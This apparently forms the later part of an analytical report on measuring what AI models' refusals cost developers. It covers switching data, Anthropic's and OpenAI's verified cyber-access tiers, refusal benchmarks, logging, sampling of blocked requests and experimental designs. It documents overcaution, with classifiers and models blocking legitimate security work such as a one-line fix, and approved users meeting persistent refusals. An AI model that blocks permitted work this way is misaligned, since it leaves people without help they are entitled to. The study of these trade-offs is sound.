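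The dispute is related to refusals because it was about which uses Anthropic would permit. But the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves, not to a classifier that kept misjudging its requests, so neither a more accurate classifier nor a narrower safety margin would have settled the dispute. Whether the limits were too cautious depends on how much harm autonomous weapons and surveillance might do, and the Pentagon's reaction isn't evidence of that.

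The majority of the appeals court agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This argument had little to do with the limits. An organisation with that worry might avoid any hosted model, even one that never refused anything, because the developer can change it at any time. It would be safer with an open-weight model on its own machines.

The finding of retaliation also makes it harder to put a dollar figure on the Pentagon's decision. The inequality assumes that a customer leaves because it does better elsewhere. But a customer that wants to punish a supplier may leave even if that makes it worse off, so its departure doesn't show that it was losing more than the cost of switching.

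One such decision can also look like many separate ones. If 20 defence contractors stopped using Claude to comply with the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic would lose 20 accounts, but only the Pentagon would have formed a view about the company's limits. The same goes for a bank whose regulator objects to stored records, or a subsidiary that follows its parent company's rules.

### How often do customers switch anyway?

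Companies often change models for reasons other than governments or retention rules, such as a lower price, a more capable model, fewer outages or more privacy. Hugging Face, for instance, liked that its attack data never left its own machines. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that the company bars its staff from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, over data security and Chinese propaganda. A company can have several of these reasons at once.

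Much of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can use many developers' models through one account. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model there grows quickly, then levels off within weeks. Applications commonly use several models at once. Some new models mostly took users from rivals, while others mostly attracted new demand.

In a broader study of the market, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and colleagues (2025) found that the leading models and developers changed often and that no single model was the most popular for every kind of work. Customers also kept using older models after newer ones came out. Staying on Opus 4.8 when Fable is available is therefore quite normal. The old model may be cheaper, or the customer may have tested its software with that model and see no reason to repeat the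 tests with a new one.

The same work found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. For security teams that moved to an open-weight model after a refusal, the refusal may have prompted the move, but the lower price makes it easier to stay. The original model's developer might not get their work back, even if it fixed the refusal six months later.

It is less clear how strongly customers respond to price. OpenRouter's usage study, *State of AI* (2025), compared models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Comparing different models hides some of the effect of price, because expensive models are usually better and that attracts users. The second estimate is therefore probably closer to what happens when a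 single model gets cheaper.

*State of AI* also grouped users by the month they started using a model and tracked how many stayed. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later. Users who started later were less likely to stay. So even with popular models, more than half of new users normally stopped within half a year, and this was before the strict classifiers of 2026.

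Large companies probably switch models less often than this. An OpenRouter customer can change models by editing a line of text, while a bank has contracts to negotiate and security reviews to repeat. The figures also track individual models, so a customer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude model would count as having stopped using Claude 4 Sonnet, even though Anthropic kept the customer.

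Still, ordinary switching on anything like this scale could easily hide the effect of refusals. Suppose 1,000 customers adopt a model and 600 would have stopped using it within five months anyway. If refusals drive away another 30, the developer sees 630 departures, about 95% of which have nothing to do with refusals. The total would be the same if the model had refused nothing and a rival's small price cut had drawn away those 30 instead.

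## Does verified access bring the work back?

Counting the customers who leave can understate the effect of refusals. A developer can learn more by loosening its safeguards for the customers harmed most by refusals and watching what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified access programmes, which loosen the cyber safeguards for users whose identity and work the company has checked.

Approval lowers *r*, the customer's yearly loss from refusals. It also raises *d*, the cost of other safety measures, because it usually comes with paperwork and stricter account security. The customer gains only if *r* falls by more than *d* rises.

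### Why the developers check people

In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" because that work is dual-use. An attacker can easily claim to be a defender, but a professional accreditation is much harder to fake.

Suppose again that a harmful answer costs $10 million and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, so the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 5,001 chance of harm. If 1 in 500 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, the developer should refuse them all. Now suppose they all apply for verification, and 80% of the honest users and 2% of the attackers pass. About 1 in 20,000 of those who pass is an attacker, so the developer can answer them. It should still refuse the rest, of whom about 1 in 103 is an attacker.

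As honest users join a verification programme, bad actors make up a larger share of the people outside it. A good programme can therefore justify a stricter default for everyone outside, including honest people who failed the check or never applied. The effect is small if few honest users join.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026 Anthropic had two cybersecurity programmes. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos to secure critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic combined them on October 6, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms.

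| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
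| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual has to show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's own red team, the staff who test its security by attacking its systems, must show that the company has a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

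For Specialized Access, the US government helps Anthropic review every application. Applicants must also explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access.

Every tier forbids some uses, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval has no effect on the biology safeguards.

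Members must normally let Anthropic store their requests and answers. Members already exempt from storage on Fable or Mythos can keep zero data retention for internal work. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to let other eligible members hold the records themselves.

The rule on clients is awkward for penetration testing firms, because approval covers only work on the member's own systems and these firms test other people's. A firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells, and the target wait is about a week. If it applies only after getting Red Team Access, the whole process takes about three weeks, even when both reviews are on time. Its staff can then use Claude for the client, but they may give the client only finished work that they have reviewed.

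Anthropic's reason is that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way to limit that risk. Claude Security, a scanning product for enterprise customers, runs Mythos on code they own and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but users can't ask Mythos for an exploit. This lowers *H*, the harm from helping an attacker, without requiring users to show a passport. It could probably bring back much of the routine code review, but not penetration testing.

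### OpenAI's programme and the 95% figure

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and warned in *Trusted access for cyber* that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work while it adjusted them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI offered vetted users a more permissive model, after some partners complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions.

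*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers on August 10. Daybreak Blue offered OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cyber safeguards, for work such as code review and incident response. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to perform better on specialised security tasks and refuse fewer of them.

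OpenAI also published the results of an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test of the two GPT-5.6 models covers only advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* repeats the test's figures soon after saying that many defenders have been getting high refusal rates, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the standard model refuses 98.5% of all security work. In one example from the test, the user wants complete code for a Mac tool that gets around the system's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies.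 Stolen cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts, so refusing that request from a stranger is hardly excessive.

The test's "completion" rate measures how often a model responds, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the answers worked. The 95% also isn't the share of an approved customer's requests that will succeed, because a real team sends a different mix of requests from the one in the test.

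In the Blue test, Sol still refused 98% of the requests without the system-level safeguards, so its own training was enough to stop nearly all of them. But this is a poor test of Blue's usefulness, because OpenAI recommends Blue for defensive work and gave no comparable figure for that. A hospital whose analysts can't get help with malware can learn almost nothing from this result about whether Blue would help them.

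Perhaps the most revealing result is that GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had built for vetted specialists, completed only 57.3% of these requests. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers met "persistent refusals" with the model. This supports Chris Thompson's complaint in July that even approved users kept running into limits. In this case, complaints also led to a measurable improvement.

GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less often than Sol but did worse on an OpenAI test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI says this is because it sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. An approved customer who goes back to Sol for that task may just want a better report.

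### Why approved users still run into refusals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI warns approved users that their requests may still be refused. A filter may block, slow or reroute a request, or the model itself may decline. Neither company says how often this happens. Some of these refusals are presumably ordinary classifier errors, but the programmes themselves cause others.

Approval may not cover the newest model, so an approved team can face the standard safeguards again each time it tries one. By November, Blue loosened the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the more capable Astra, which required Red. OpenAI advised Blue users who wanted fewer refusals to choose Sol or Luna. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI would first offer GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, who would need separate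 approval.

Anthropic's October changes may have had a similar effect. On September 2, in an email headed *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), it told one successful applicant that "basic pentesting" would no longer be blocked by default. On the newer models, penetration testing requires Red Team Access. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already use, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A small company in the Defense tier would have good reason to run its penetration tests on an older model. The developer would see a rollback, but the cause would be the programme's rules rather than a poor opinion of the new model.

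Sometimes approved customers are still refused because nobody has switched the access on. On most of Anthropic's products, after approval, an administrator must assign the access to particular people or workspaces. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Administrators count towards the limit. At OpenAI, a program that calls GPT-6.1 Terra without the right setting gets the standard safeguards, even if the customer has Red. A developer that mistook these refusals for classifier errors could spend weeks retraining a classifier when the customer needed a clearer error message.

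### What verification costs

In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 19, 2026), techtipsy, a blogger who develops software, describes a case where applying for verified access seemed absurd. Techtipsy asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product in development. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and techtipsy agreed to the repair, but the safeguards stopped it.

techtipsy knew about the verification programme, but objected to waiting several business days, giving up any exemption from data storage and handing over an ID or passport, with no guarantee of approval. The author finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

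The complaint about storage is overstated, since some customers can keep their exemption. The wait is also shorter. Anthropic aimed for seven business days in early October and now aims for two days for Defense Access. But having to wait two days and provide a passport is still out of proportion to a one-line repair.

Anthropic says that members of the public can use its ordinary models to review code and patch known issues, so it would presumably agree that techtipsy shouldn't have needed to apply. The refusal was therefore probably a classifier error or part of the safety margin, and verification was the wrong remedy. But techtipsy also wants to know whether published exploits would work against the product, which is closer to the work Anthropic does want people to apply for.

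Others tried to get verified but couldn't. A security researcher described the problem in a post on OpenAI's forum titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. Anthropic had approved the researcher at once, but OpenAI's system kept giving an error after the identity check had succeeded. A colleague on the same team got access after a few tries. The researcher wrote that lack of access was the only reason they hadn't yet moved from Claude Code to Codex.

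Another user had been approved since April, but the account's work email couldn't meet OpenAI's new security requirements. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, OpenAI support suggested using a personal address, but the new account failed verification. A third user lost access on July 7 because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, the user describes being unable to regain it.

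People whose applications go smoothly rarely post about it, so these cases are weak evidence of how often verification fails. But OpenAI has admitted that it removed access from some Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process. It told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In August, OpenAI offered no retries or appeals after a failed verification. It now allows another attempt in some cases, though support staff still can't overrule the result.

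The researcher's case also shows that verification can make it harder to switch suppliers. Approval at Anthropic doesn't carry over to OpenAI, so a security team that switches has to be verified again and may fail. This raises *s*, the burden of switching, in the earlier inequality. Anthropic kept a customer who would have liked to leave but would look satisfied with Claude in its records. When verified security customers stay with a developer, that is therefore weaker evidence that its refusals don't bother them.

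Members also have to trust the company with sensitive work. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that would compete with their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later said that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. That policy is much more defensible, but a researcher who has found a valuable unpublished flaw may not want to rely on a clarification.

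Verification won't bring back the work of customers who will never be given access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose main business isn't defence, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The exploit dealer Crowdfense might well not qualify even if it wanted to. These exclusions may be right, because a developer can't easily control where an exploit goes after it is sold.

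### What the programmes can measure

An application is useful evidence because it takes effort and comes with a description of the blocked work. Let *k* be what a year of approval would save a customer, after the cost of meeting the programme's conditions. If the chance of approval is *q* and applying costs *a*, the customer should apply when

*qk* > *a*.

Suppose applying for verified access takes $2,000 of staff time and has an 80% chance of success. A firm will apply only if it expects access to save it more than $2,500 a year. In the earlier example, refusals had to cost a company more than $150,000 a year before it would leave. The developer can therefore learn of much smaller losses from applications than from departures, and it does so while it still has the customer.

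Anthropic requires applicants for Specialized Access to list what they can't do in the tier below, which makes the information they provide especially valuable. A developer could ask every applicant for a few examples of refused requests, which would give it a record of lost work from people whose identity it had checked. It should still expect some exaggeration, since applicants want approval.

The developer can compare an account's usage before and after approval. If a firm used Claude for malware analysis in spring, stopped when refusals increased, and started again within days of being approved, the work has probably come back. But if its requests rise from 2,000 a month to 5,000, approval may not explain the whole increase, since firms often apply because they have new security work. If a new contract would have raised the number to 4,000 anyway, approval added only 1,000.

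A change of model can also make the comparison unreliable. Anthropic's October tiers arrived with access to new models, so an old member who used Claude more in November may just have preferred Opus 5.5 to its predecessor. Daybreak Red has the same problem, because GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol in both ability and how often it refuses. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, whom OpenAI quotes, said the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of intermittent effort. His account doesn't show how much of the earlier delay was due to refusals.

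Daybreak Blue allows a cleaner comparison because approved users can switch Daybreak on or off in Codex. If GPT-6 Sol refuses a request with Daybreak off and answers the same request with it on, the standard safeguards very likely caused the refusal. OpenAI could count such pairs without waiting for customers to leave, although the count would miss users who keep Daybreak on all the time.

Neither company appears to have published how many people apply, how many it approves, or how many customers return. Anthropic says that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews, but a shortage of reviewers can also cause a backlog. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* presents what it calls the first public map of how the industry uses the programme, but the map does not count applicants, and the security vendor that published it is promoting its own acceptance.

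Anthropic has published results from Project Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, Claims Journal reports. More than 33,000 of the flaws found by the partners and by Anthropic's own scanning have so far been rated critical or high severity. These numbers suggest that giving trusted defenders a capable model can be very valuable, but they don't show how much of that work the standard safeguards would have prevented, or whether any partner had previously given up on Claude.

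No named organisation is known to have left a model over refusals and returned after verification. OpenAI loosened access for OpenCode and Hugging Face, but OpenCode isn't known to have left, and there is no report that Hugging Face moved its analysis back.

The programme doesn't record the losses of people who never apply, and together they may lose more than those who do. Suppose 100 firms would each save $15,000 a year from approval, and 20,000 developers like techtipsy would each save $100. If applying takes time and privacy that a firm values at $2,000 and a developer at $200, all the firms apply and none of the developers do. The company can then recover up to $1.5 million of lost work a year through its programme, while the developers' loss of $2 million a year goes unrecorded.

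## What should a developer record, and how can it isolate the effect of refusals?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of how much work its refusals drive away. A developer could make one by keeping a few more records, having people read a sample of blocked requests, and comparing the customers a stricter filter affects with those it doesn't. No developer is known to do all of this, but most of the parts already exist.

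### Seven records to keep

| Record | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, by account and kind of task | Shows which customers refusals affect most | One agent stuck in a loop can produce hundreds |
| Retries after a refusal | Gives a rough idea of how much the customer wanted the answer | Attackers retry too |
| Fallbacks, and whether the customer used the weaker answer | Separates an interruption from lost work | The customer may have had no alternative |
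| Version changes, and who made them | Separates a customer's rollback from an automatic one | Many customers stay on old versions anyway |
| Spending by kind of work | Reveals a task that leaves while the account stays | Work also stops when a project ends |
| The reason a customer gives for leaving | Brings up other causes, such as price | It is only the customer's own account |
| Prospects who declined to buy, and why | Leaves some trace of customers who never arrived | Sales staff rarely talk to small firms |

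A developer can collect several of these automatically. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the reply includes the policy area, such as "cyber", according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The same field shows whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined it, according to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing. On Amazon's cloud, AWS can attach a one-time credit to a refusal, which the customer redeems by sending the request to another Claude model. The credit is for billing, but it also links the refusal to the retry.

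Customers may have worse records than the developer. A refusal from Fable 5 is technically a successful response, so a company that monitors only failed requests will miss every refusal. But it will notice the error that a zero-retention account gets when it calls the model without permission, so it could honestly report that data storage was its main problem.

"Cyber" covers tasks ranging from debugging to writing exploits, so the developer also needs its own label for the task. A system other than the safety classifier should label both answered and blocked requests. Otherwise a stricter classifier would count more requests as security work, and the amount of security work would seem to rise while customers were taking it elsewhere.

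A developer can also record how many people had requests refused. OpenAI encourages companies to send a separate identifier for each end user, so that it can suspend one suspicious user rather than the whole organisation. A developer could use the same identifier to tell whether 50 refusals went to one engineer or to 50 different engineers.

When customers leave, the developer should first ask what they tried to do that didn't work, and only then show them a list of possible reasons, because a list that includes "too many refusals" invites that answer. The developer can then compare the answer with the logs. A customer who blames refusals but had only two in six months probably left for some other reason. One who complains of poor quality after hundreds of fallbacks may be describing refusals without knowing it.

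### What the records miss

Fallbacks keep customers with the supplier, which can hide what those customers lost. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall when Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran it with fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. Counting every fallback as a failure lowered the overall score only to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

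The overall score didn't show the large number of fallbacks in one subject. Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the science questions in Fable 5's place, so the fallbacks did little harm there. They would do much more harm on a task that Opus can't do. To measure this harm, a developer could run a sample of legitimate blocked requests through both models internally and have specialists compare the answers. This would add little risk because nobody outside the company would see Fable 5's answers.

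Some customers avoid refusals by choosing a different model in advance. Anthropic tells users that Fable 5 can help with routine cybersecurity tasks but that they "should expect high fallback rates". Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* recommends deliberately sending security work to Opus 4.8. A company that follows this advice generates no refusals and looks like a satisfied user of an older model. Box also suggests that companies track their fallback rate to support a later application for trusted access. Developers could ask customers for those figures.

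Many customers stay on older versions for reasons other than refusals. A rollback is better evidence that refusals were the cause if it comes soon after a run of them and affects only the kind of work the model refused.

Customers with several providers tend to move one task at a time between them. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month with a developer, including $1,500 on malware analysis. If it moves the malware analysis elsewhere but spends $2,000 more on coding, its bill rises to $10,500 and the developer sees a growing account.

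Market share is no better a measure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading US developers made up only 23% of traffic on OpenRouter by July 2026, although their absolute use was still rising. A developer could lose share because cheaper models attracted new work, even if it kept all its existing work.

With zero data retention, a developer might still be able to count refusals, but it couldn't read the requests later. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards puts the stored records in the customer's own cloud, so the customer would have to help with any review. Without that help, a sample of blocked requests would leave out those from many banks and hospitals.

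A developer may be unable to identify customers who buy its model through a cloud reseller. If a company moves from Anthropic's own platform to Amazon's, Anthropic may see an account close even though the company still uses Claude. The developer would need the cloud company to match the accounts, or at least to supply totals by type of customer.

### How many blocked requests were legitimate?

A developer can read a random sample of blocked requests, since it can't read them all. Two security specialists could independently sort each request into the four categories in Anthropic's description of the Fable 5 safeguards, with a third settling disagreements. They should see the surrounding conversation, since a pasted file may have triggered the classifier. The sample should also include some answered requests, so that the specialists can't assume a classifier flagged everything they read.

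Suppose they review 400 blocked requests and judge 300 to be legitimate. The estimate is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 percentage points. The true share is probably between 71% and 79%.

This is the share of blocks that were wrong, not the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocked. If it blocked 10,000 security requests in the month, about 7,500 were legitimate. If the model also answered 240,000 legitimate security requests, the classifier blocked only about 3% of all legitimate ones. People easily confuse such figures. SecurityBrief quotes a practitioner who read Anthropic's launch figure, which includes justified blocks, as a false positive rate of roughly 5%.

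The 4-point margin also assumes that the 400 requests are independent. If they come from 40 accounts with ten requests each, and requests from the same account have a correlation of 0.3, the margin roughly doubles to 8 points. Taking one request from each of 400 accounts avoids the problem but gives a company with 5,000 blocks the same weight as a company with one.

A larger sample doesn't correct bad labels. For a study of refusals, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) labelled 3,500 model replies by hand and then had GPT-4 Turbo label them too. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Pasch then examined 50 of the disagreements and found the human label right in 49, but the check was apparently not independent of the original labelling, which makes the result less reassuring.

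A developer that lets an AI model do the labelling alone might undercount its mistaken refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated refusals made on ethical grounds more favourably than people did.

The specialists should be allowed to say when they can't decide. If 40 of the remaining 100 requests are undecidable, the legitimate share of the sample is somewhere between 75% and 85%, a wider range than the margin of error alone would give. The developer could narrow the range by contacting some of the customers, or by checking whether they later passed verification.

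### What do people do after a wrongful refusal?

Banks and shops have studied a similar problem for years. When a bank declines a suspicious card payment, it may stop a thief or turn away an honest customer, and it wants to know how many of those honest customers never come back.

Surveys may not accurately measure how many customers leave after a payment is wrongly declined. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) reports that 39% of cardholders who had this happen said they abandoned the card. In a survey reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2020), 33% of shoppers said they wouldn't return to a retailer after a wrongful decline. But it is easy to threaten to leave in a survey, and people may not remember exactly why they stopped using a card.

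Records of card use seem more reliable. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) says that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* cites data from Fiserv, a payments technology company, showing that the number of active cards fell by 20% among those with two or more wrongful declines, and monthly spending on them fell by 15% compared with cards that had none.

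However, the cards with two or more wrongful declines had started with higher average spending, about $2,100 a month compared with $850 for cards with none. Someone furnishing a house might spend heavily for three months, run into two declines, and then spend less because the house is furnished. Similarly, a security team investigating a break-in may send thousands of requests in a week, get many refusals, and then stop because the investigation is finished.

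American Banker also notes that many people keep trying other cards until one works, much as a gateway sends a refused request to another model. The first bank loses the payment but may keep the customer. To calculate what false alarms cost a card issuer, *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) had to assume that half of wrongly blocked purchases wouldn't be made on the card.

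Research on chatbots has mostly measured what users prefer. Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same request. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16% and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38%. Users seem to have disliked losing the help much more than hearing the warning, although the different kinds of reply were given to different kinds of request.

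A vote on Chatbot Arena is free, and the user already has the other model's answer on the screen, so the vote doesn't show whether a company would pay to switch. Votes can still suggest where refused work might go. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used similar data to estimate how refusals affect the market, and found that stricter proprietary models let lower-quality open-source models compete for risky requests.

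A developer should also be wary of assuming that more pleasant refusals solve the problem. Of the refusal styles in the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. But a security analyst who gets general advice without the usable details may rate it higher than a direct refusal and still have to do the work by hand.

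The closest precedent for measuring behaviour comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. A model that generates its answers partly at random may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one another time. Kireyev searched two public collections of conversations for such cases and compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting statistically for the content and riskiness of each request. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal clearly lowered the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

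Without the adjustment, refusals often looked much worse. For the open model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points and might have been zero. People who sent risky requests were less likely to continue whatever the model answered. A developer that simply compared refused customers with everyone else could overstate the effect of refusals in the same way.

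Kireyev found that refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to make users more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. A developer that treated activity as satisfaction might conclude that these refusals were good for business, so it should record retries separately from new work.

The method could suit the erratic refusals that security researchers complained about in July 2026, but not a rule that blocks nearly every penetration test, because it needs comparable requests that got an answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests it received, which left Kireyev too few comparable answered requests for a precise estimate. The study also measured only whether someone sent another message, not whether an organisation moved its work.

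### Comparing customers before and after a change

When a developer changes a classifier, it can measure how much behavior changed among the customers most affected and among the rest, then subtract one change from the other. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

In an invented example, a developer with 200 security customers tightens its cyber classifier and then counts the accounts that cut their monthly spending by more than half.

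| Share of accounts cutting spending sharply | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security customers | 3% | 8% | +5 points |
| Other customers | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
| Difference | | | +3 points |

Of the 200 security accounts, 16 (8%) cut their spending afterwards. Six would have done so in an ordinary month, and the 2-point rise among other customers suggests that something other than the classifier accounts for another four. That leaves six accounts, or 3 points, to attribute to the classifier.

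Even this estimate is very uncertain. If there are 2,000 other customers and the accounts behave independently, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or with an effect of 15 accounts. The developer would need roughly 500 security customers to reduce the margin to 3 points. It could also learn more from the customers it has by measuring how much each account spends on security work, because a company that cuts such work by 40% is useful evidence even if it remains a customer.

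The calculation also assumes that, without the new classifier, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption is hard to defend for the summer of 2026, because Fable 5 returned from its suspension with the stricter classifier already in place, so the "after" period combines the effects of the suspension and the classifier. The model had also been available for only three days before the suspension, which leaves almost no "before" period. A developer would have to use each customer's spending on all Claude models instead.

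Prices also changed. Until July 7, Anthropic included Fable 5 in several subscription plans for up to half of their weekly usage limits. After that, subscribers needed usage credits. If security teams were more likely than other customers to pay by usage from the start, the two groups' spending would have diverged even with no refusals. The dispute over data retention could have the same effect if one group contained more banks.

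The new classifier also flagged ordinary coding more often, so it affected the comparison group too. If that caused 1 of the 2 points among other customers, only the remaining point should be subtracted, and the effect on security customers would be 4 points, or eight accounts. The looser biology classifier in August could have distorted later comparisons in the opposite direction, because keeping some of the other customers from leaving would make the security customers look worse.

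Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, warn that comparing adjacent periods can make a seasonal dip look like a customer in decline. They propose comparing each period with the same period a year earlier. For example, a penetration testing firm whose clients all want their tests done by the end of the year would otherwise look like a departing customer every January.

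Because customers tend to move one task at a time, a developer may do better to compare two kinds of work in the same account. A suspension, a price change or a lawyer's objection should affect a company's security work and its ordinary coding alike. If security spending falls by 30% and other spending in the same accounts falls by 20%, the 10-point gap is better evidence of the effect of refusals than the 30% fall. The gap would be too small if some companies moved their coding along with their security work.

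The developer should also run the calculation for earlier months in which no classifier changed. If it finds a 3-point "effect" in those months too, the groups weren't moving alike and the method doesn't work for them.

### Using chance to decide who gets a change first

A developer can avoid much of this guesswork by introducing a change to randomly chosen accounts first. Half the customers might get a new classifier this month and the rest next month. Because the halves are chosen at random, a price change or a rival's launch should affect both about equally.

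Delaying a change for half the customers is easy to justify when the developer is loosening a safeguard it has already tested, because everyone gets the benefit and half just wait a few weeks longer. It is much harder to justify when the developer is closing a known gap, because an attacker with several accounts could find one where the gap is still open. Anthropic trained its stricter classifier in June 2026 to close a gap that had led to US export controls on Fable 5, so it could hardly have left half its customers on the old classifier when the model returned.

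A developer can also vary the threshold itself. The payments company Stripe scores each payment for its risk of fraud and blocks those with high scores. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's talk about Stripe's methods, describes the simplest version, which lets through a random 5% of the payments Stripe would have blocked. In the talk's example, 100,000 payments score above the limit and Stripe releases 5,000, of which 1,000 prove legitimate. Stripe can then estimate that about 20,000 of the 100,000 were legitimate.

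Manapat's improved version releases more payments that score just above the limit and almost none with the highest scores. To correct for this, the analysis weights each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five. This method teaches Stripe most about the cases where it is least certain, and lets it set a budget for the fraud it accepts.

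An AI developer couldn't copy this directly. Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, usually within a couple of months, but an AI developer may never learn what someone did with an exploit. Although the developer could see how legitimate customers respond when its model answers more of their requests, it would still need specialists to judge which requests were legitimate.

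The harm could also cost far more. In the earlier example, a request with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage had an expected cost of $200. Manapat imagines a risk team allowing $10,000 of deliberate losses a month, which would cover only 50 such requests.

Attackers could also exploit the randomness. If every blocked request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. So the developer should make the random choice once for each account and keep it fixed. It should also limit the experiment to benign and low-risk requests near the refusal threshold, and never let a prohibited request through. Randomly making the threshold stricter would avoid helping attackers but could leave a hospital without help during a break-in.

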